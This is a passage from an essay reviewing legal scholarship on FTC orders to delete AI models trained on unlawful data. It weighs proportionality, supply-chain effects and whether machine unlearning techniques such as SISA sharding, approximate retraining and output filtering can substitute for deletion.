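Deletion is harder to apply to models that a company bought from someone else. Suppose a retailer buys a general image model and adapts it using customers' photographs that it had no right to use. The adapted model falls within the usual wording, but the seller's original was not trained on the photographs. In either of two cases, the retailer would lose only its own adaptations. If the changes were stored in a separate file, it could delete that file and keep the original. If the adaptation changed the weights throughout, it would have to delete its version and buy a clean copy.

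If the seller used unlawful data, every customer's adapted model derives in part from those data. Deleting only the seller's copy would leave the customers' versions running, but ordering the customers to delete theirs would punish companies that may have done nothing wrong. Hutson and Winters raise the problem of bought models in the draft but do not resolve it. The same problem arises when one model produces training data for another. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers who trained a face analysis system on synthetic images that other models had helped create from real ones. It is unclear how far down such a chain the phrase "in whole or in part" would reach.

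Checking that a company has complied is difficult too. The Kurbo order required the company to provide a sworn statement and keep records of its compliance for ten years. A company may resist closer inspection by claiming its models are trade secrets. The AI expert Lance Elliot told Fortune that companies can easily restore a deleted model because other copies are likely to exist.

Hutson and Winters propose independent, publicly funded bodies with the power to trace which models an order covers and confirm that the company has deleted them. Inspectors could search servers and backups and compare what they find with training records, which would be more reliable than a sworn statement. They still could not rule out a copy on an employee's drive or with a former customer.

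## Whether deletion is disproportionate, and Hutson's turn to machine unlearning

Model deletion is easiest to defend when the unlawful data gave the model most of its value. Wilf-Townsend thinks this was plausibly true of the FTC's early cases. Cambridge Analytica, for instance, invested heavily in getting the Facebook data, apparently to build its models. But the usual wording of the orders would also cover a large language model whose developer had unlawfully used one 500-word blog post.

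### The "no bad bytes" rule

FTC commissioners have defended deletion as a way to take away the gains from wrongdoing, but disgorgement, the legal remedy for doing that, has limits that the deletion orders lack. A court normally awards only the net profit attributable to the wrong. The claimant must support a reasonable estimate of that profit with evidence, and the court leaves out gains too remote from the wrong. If a trader makes $1 million in a year and $50,000 of it comes from an illegal deal, the trader has to give up the $50,000.

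Wilf-Townsend uses Shakespeare to show how far deletion can depart from this. The complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the total. If using the works had been unlawful, an order in the FTC's usual form would require OpenAI to delete GPT-4, even though the model would probably write code and translate documents about as well without them.

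The result is similar if a larger share of the data is unlawful. Suppose the share is 0.01% and the model cost $78 million to train, the estimate Wilf-Townsend cites for GPT-4. If every piece of data accounts for an equal share of the cost, the unlawful part accounts for $7,800, but a deletion order would destroy the whole $78 million model. Even if the FTC multiplied the $7,800 by ten because it catches only one violation in ten, the penalty would be $78,000, a thousandth of the cost of deletion.

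The equal-share assumption can mislead because some data are worth far more than others. If the 0.01% consisted of medical records and the company sold the model to hospitals, most of its sales might depend on them. But if other data contained the same information, the unlawful part might have added nothing. Training cost is also a poor guide to a model's value, since a successful model can earn many times what it cost. Neither figure measures harm to the people in the data, which could far exceed $7,800 if, for example, a model revealed a woman's address to a stalker.

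The calculation also treats the model as irreplaceable. A company that still had its lawful data could use it to train a new model. Its loss would then be the cost of retraining plus any income it missed in the meantime, which could be more or less than $78 million.

Wilf-Townsend wants courts and agencies to start with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, deletion might still be justified, depending on how blameworthy the company was, whether deletion would cause more hardship than it would prevent, and whether a milder order would work.

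On blame, Hutson contrasts companies that knowingly break the law with developers who trusted a supplier's false account of its data. One of his examples of a knowing violator is Amazon. According to the FTC, Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it had not deleted location data customers had asked it to delete, and each time it failed to fix the problem.

To compare hardships, he draws on cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbor's land. Courts usually let such a building stand and make its owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion. A model with a small amount of unlawful training data might survive for the same reasons. The result could be different if the model kept exposing someone's private information and only deletion would stop it. A court should also consider outsiders, such as businesses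 that rely on the model or other people whose privacy the model violates.

He suggests milder orders, including output filters, further training, machine unlearning and, in copyright cases, a fee each time the model produces something too close to the plaintiff's work. He acknowledges that these may work only partly and that judges would need technical help to supervise them.

In her Jotwell review, Kaminski objects that estimating the data's contribution brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often do, since it is clear without an exact figure that one novel adds little to GPT-4. That is convincing for very large and very specialized models, but less so for a general model that a company has adapted with a small unlawful dataset, which he accepts is a hard case. Poor provenance records would again help the company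 if the FTC had to show how much the data contributed.

Still, his objection is strong when only a tiny share of the training data is unlawful, particularly in private lawsuits. A blogger with a trivial loss could demand a large settlement from a company that might otherwise lose its main product.

### Deletion in the AI supply chain

According to Kaminski's review, Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion often has little effect on the company that broke the law, while disrupting companies that had nothing to do with the violation. One company may collect the data, another may train a model on them, and many others may build products on that model.

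Suppose a data broker lies about consent and sells a million photographs to a developer. The broker has no model, so a deletion order does not penalize it. The developer loses its model, and so does a museum that used it to caption its collection. Wilf-Townsend's first step would not prevent this, because if the developer trained only on those photographs, all of the model's value came from unlawful data and deletion would look proportionate.

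Lee wants enforcers to match the remedy to the harm, consider how it affects everyone in the supply chain, and have more remedies to choose from. Kaminski highlights Lee's comparison with product recalls, which range from warning labels and minor repairs to halting production and giving refunds. A recall depends on a pattern of dangerous defects. Lee accepts that removing a model entirely could be justified if the offense was egregious or the potential harm was great.

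The recall comparison is less useful for unlawful training data, because the model may have no defect to repair. In the broker example, a large fine on the broker would do more than any order about the model.

### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning could in principle avoid much of the damage that worries both critics, because the rest of the model stays in use. In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad examine whether unlearning can satisfy privacy law. They divide the methods into structural removal, approximate retraining and output suppression.

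Structural removal rebuilds all or part of the model without the data. The simplest version is to retrain from scratch. A cheaper version is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. With the ten thousand house records from the earlier example, it would work as follows:

1. The developer splits the records into ten groups, called shards, of a thousand each.
2. It fits a separate line to each shard, so that no record affects more than one line.
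3. Within each shard, it adds the records in slices and saves a copy of the result after each slice.
4. To price a house, it averages the ten lines' predictions.
5. To remove a record, it goes back to the last copy saved before that record came in and refits that one line without it. The other nine lines stay as they were.

The new model contains nothing learned from the deleted record, because no part of it was trained on that record. This is the strongest guarantee available short of deleting the whole model. Hutson and colleagues cite a 2024 article on "model disgorgement" by Achille and colleagues, which reports that splitting a model in this way can reduce the computation needed for forgetting to about 0.3% of full retraining, with a slight loss of accuracy. Large models still take a lot of computation to change. In the largest image experiment in the original SISA study, retraining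 each shard took eight high-end graphics processors.

The savings also depend on where the unlawful records are. If ten unlawful records were scattered at random across the ten shards, they would affect six or seven shards on average, and the developer would have to redo most of the training. If the developer had kept each supplier's records in a separate shard, it might have to redo the training for only one. So SISA works best for companies that track where their data came from. It doesn't help with a model that a company has already trained as a single unit.

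Approximate retraining starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights. One method adjusts them to increase the model's error on the unwanted examples, while continuing ordinary training on the others. Another adds random noise to the weights that matter most for the unwanted data. Both methods take much less computation than retraining from scratch, but they may leave traces of that data that a determined investigator can find.

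The article's most striking example is a 2023 experiment in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. The process took about one GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with 184,000 for the model's original training. Hutson and colleagues attribute this result to the noise method, but they then describe fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. Eldan and Russinovich identified the expressions most closely associated with the books, replaced them with neutral ones and trained the model to prefer the neutral ones.

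The article also overstates the result when it says the model forgot every line of the books. Eldan and Russinovich judged the model by its outputs, and a model can stop producing a passage while its weights still hold some of the information. Their task was also easier than many legal cases would be, because Harry Potter is one subject with a distinctive vocabulary, whereas unlawfully collected personal data may concern millions of unrelated people.

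Output suppression controls what users see but leaves the unwanted information in the model. A developer can instruct the model not to reveal personal data, train it to refuse such requests, or screen its answers with a separate filter. New instructions or filters can take effect within minutes and cost very little. But users often find ways around them, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. The company may also have to keep the information it is supposed to hide, such as a person's name, so that the filter can block every mention of it. Hutson and colleagues rightly say that suppression does not satisfy a legal duty to delete.

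### The limits of unlearning

Hutson and colleagues rely heavily on *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, in which Cooper and colleagues explain why even perfectly removing data from a model may not control what it produces. Models combine information from many sources, so a model might generate something close to a deleted document without having trained on it. For example, if a developer removed a man's medical file, the model might still infer his illness from his public posts.

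How much this matters depends on the purpose of the order. If the FTC wants to take away what a company gained from the medical file, retraining without it is enough, and a later inference from public posts doesn't matter. If it wants to protect the man's privacy, that inference is the problem, and the company may need a filter as well. Deleting the whole model would achieve both aims, but only until the company trained another on the same posts.

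Approximate methods are less reliable for either purpose. Wilf-Townsend cites 2024 tests by Shi and colleagues in which unlearning algorithms generally failed to prevent privacy leaks and could make the rest of the model worse. Hutson and colleagues add, citing a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, that careless fine-tuning can create new leaks by making the model fit the remaining data too closely. These problems seriously weaken a company's case for keeping its model after only a quick fix.

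Unlearning can also expose the person it is meant to protect. Someone with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can compare the two versions' predictions and work out whose data the company removed. In some cases this comparison reveals more than an attack on the original model alone.

There is also no agreed test for whether a model has forgotten something. An inspector would do better to check the deletion process, for example by repeating a SISA deletion and seeing whether it produces the same weights. That requires access to the training data and saved copies of the model, so the company under investigation would have to cooperate.

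### Hutson's change of position

In the earlier article, Hutson and Winters defended model deletion's bluntness as a deliberate deterrent. Hutson and colleagues now argue that a remedy should be proportionate to the violation and the risk to individuals. If one person's data among billions of training examples were unlawful, they write, deleting the model would be "an extreme and arguably disproportionate step". They also adopt Wilf-Townsend's suggestion that a settlement should distinguish negligent from willful misuse.

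Their proposals begin with the investigation, in which the FTC or a state attorney general would ask what data a company trained on, whether it can remove a consumer's data from its models, and, if not, why. Either could also order the company to stop training on suspect data in the meantime.

A settlement would then require the company to remove the unlawful data's influence if feasible, and to delete the model if not. It would specify acceptable techniques, tests and deadlines, and a company that failed to meet these requirements would have to delete part or all of the model. The order would also cover models derived from the original, and could require reports for up to twenty years. Because deletion would remain the fallback, companies would have a reason to build models from which they can remove data.

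The proposal is weakest in its choice of acceptable techniques. Hutson and colleagues say that only structural or other certified methods give a defensible assurance of erasure, yet the techniques they list for settlements include fine-tuning and added noise, which they say can leave traces. They would also require tests and output filters, but filters hide information without removing it, and no agreed test can confirm that the information is gone. An agency that followed the list could let a company keep some of the benefit of its violation. It would be safer to accept approximate methods only when the unlawful data contributed little and the remaining risk to individuals was low.

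Proportionate remedies also deter less. In the earlier example, unlawful data added $5 million to a model worth $100 million, and the FTC caught one violation in ten. Perfect unlearning would remove only the $5 million, so breaking the law would still be profitable on average unless unlearning was very expensive. The FTC would need to add a substantial fine, which it often cannot obtain for a first violation of Section 5. Hutson and colleagues recommend combining unlearning with fines and restrictions on data use, but do not work out how large the fines should be.

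Hutson still holds that deleting the training data is not enough and that companies should collect less data and record where it came from. He also still supports deleting the whole model when unlawful data are spread throughout it or the company cannot separate them out. The main change is that he now treats deleting the model as the fallback. He does not withdraw the old article in the new one, and since he wrote the two with different co-authors, they don't show exactly how far his own view has moved.

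His research on training data may help explain the change. Hutson and his co-authors audited DataComp CommonPool, a large public dataset of images and captions scraped from the web, and found personal information in it even though its creators had tried to remove some. Other large scraped datasets probably have the same problem, since nobody can check every item by hand. If using even a little of that information was unlawful, a strict "in whole or in part" rule could apply to most models trained on scraped data.

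In the United States, a dataset can contain personal information and still be lawful, because state privacy laws often exempt publicly available information. Hutson and his co-authors on the audit want to rethink that exemption and limit indiscriminate scraping. Such a limit would apply before training, when leaving out a photograph is far easier than removing its influence from a finished model.
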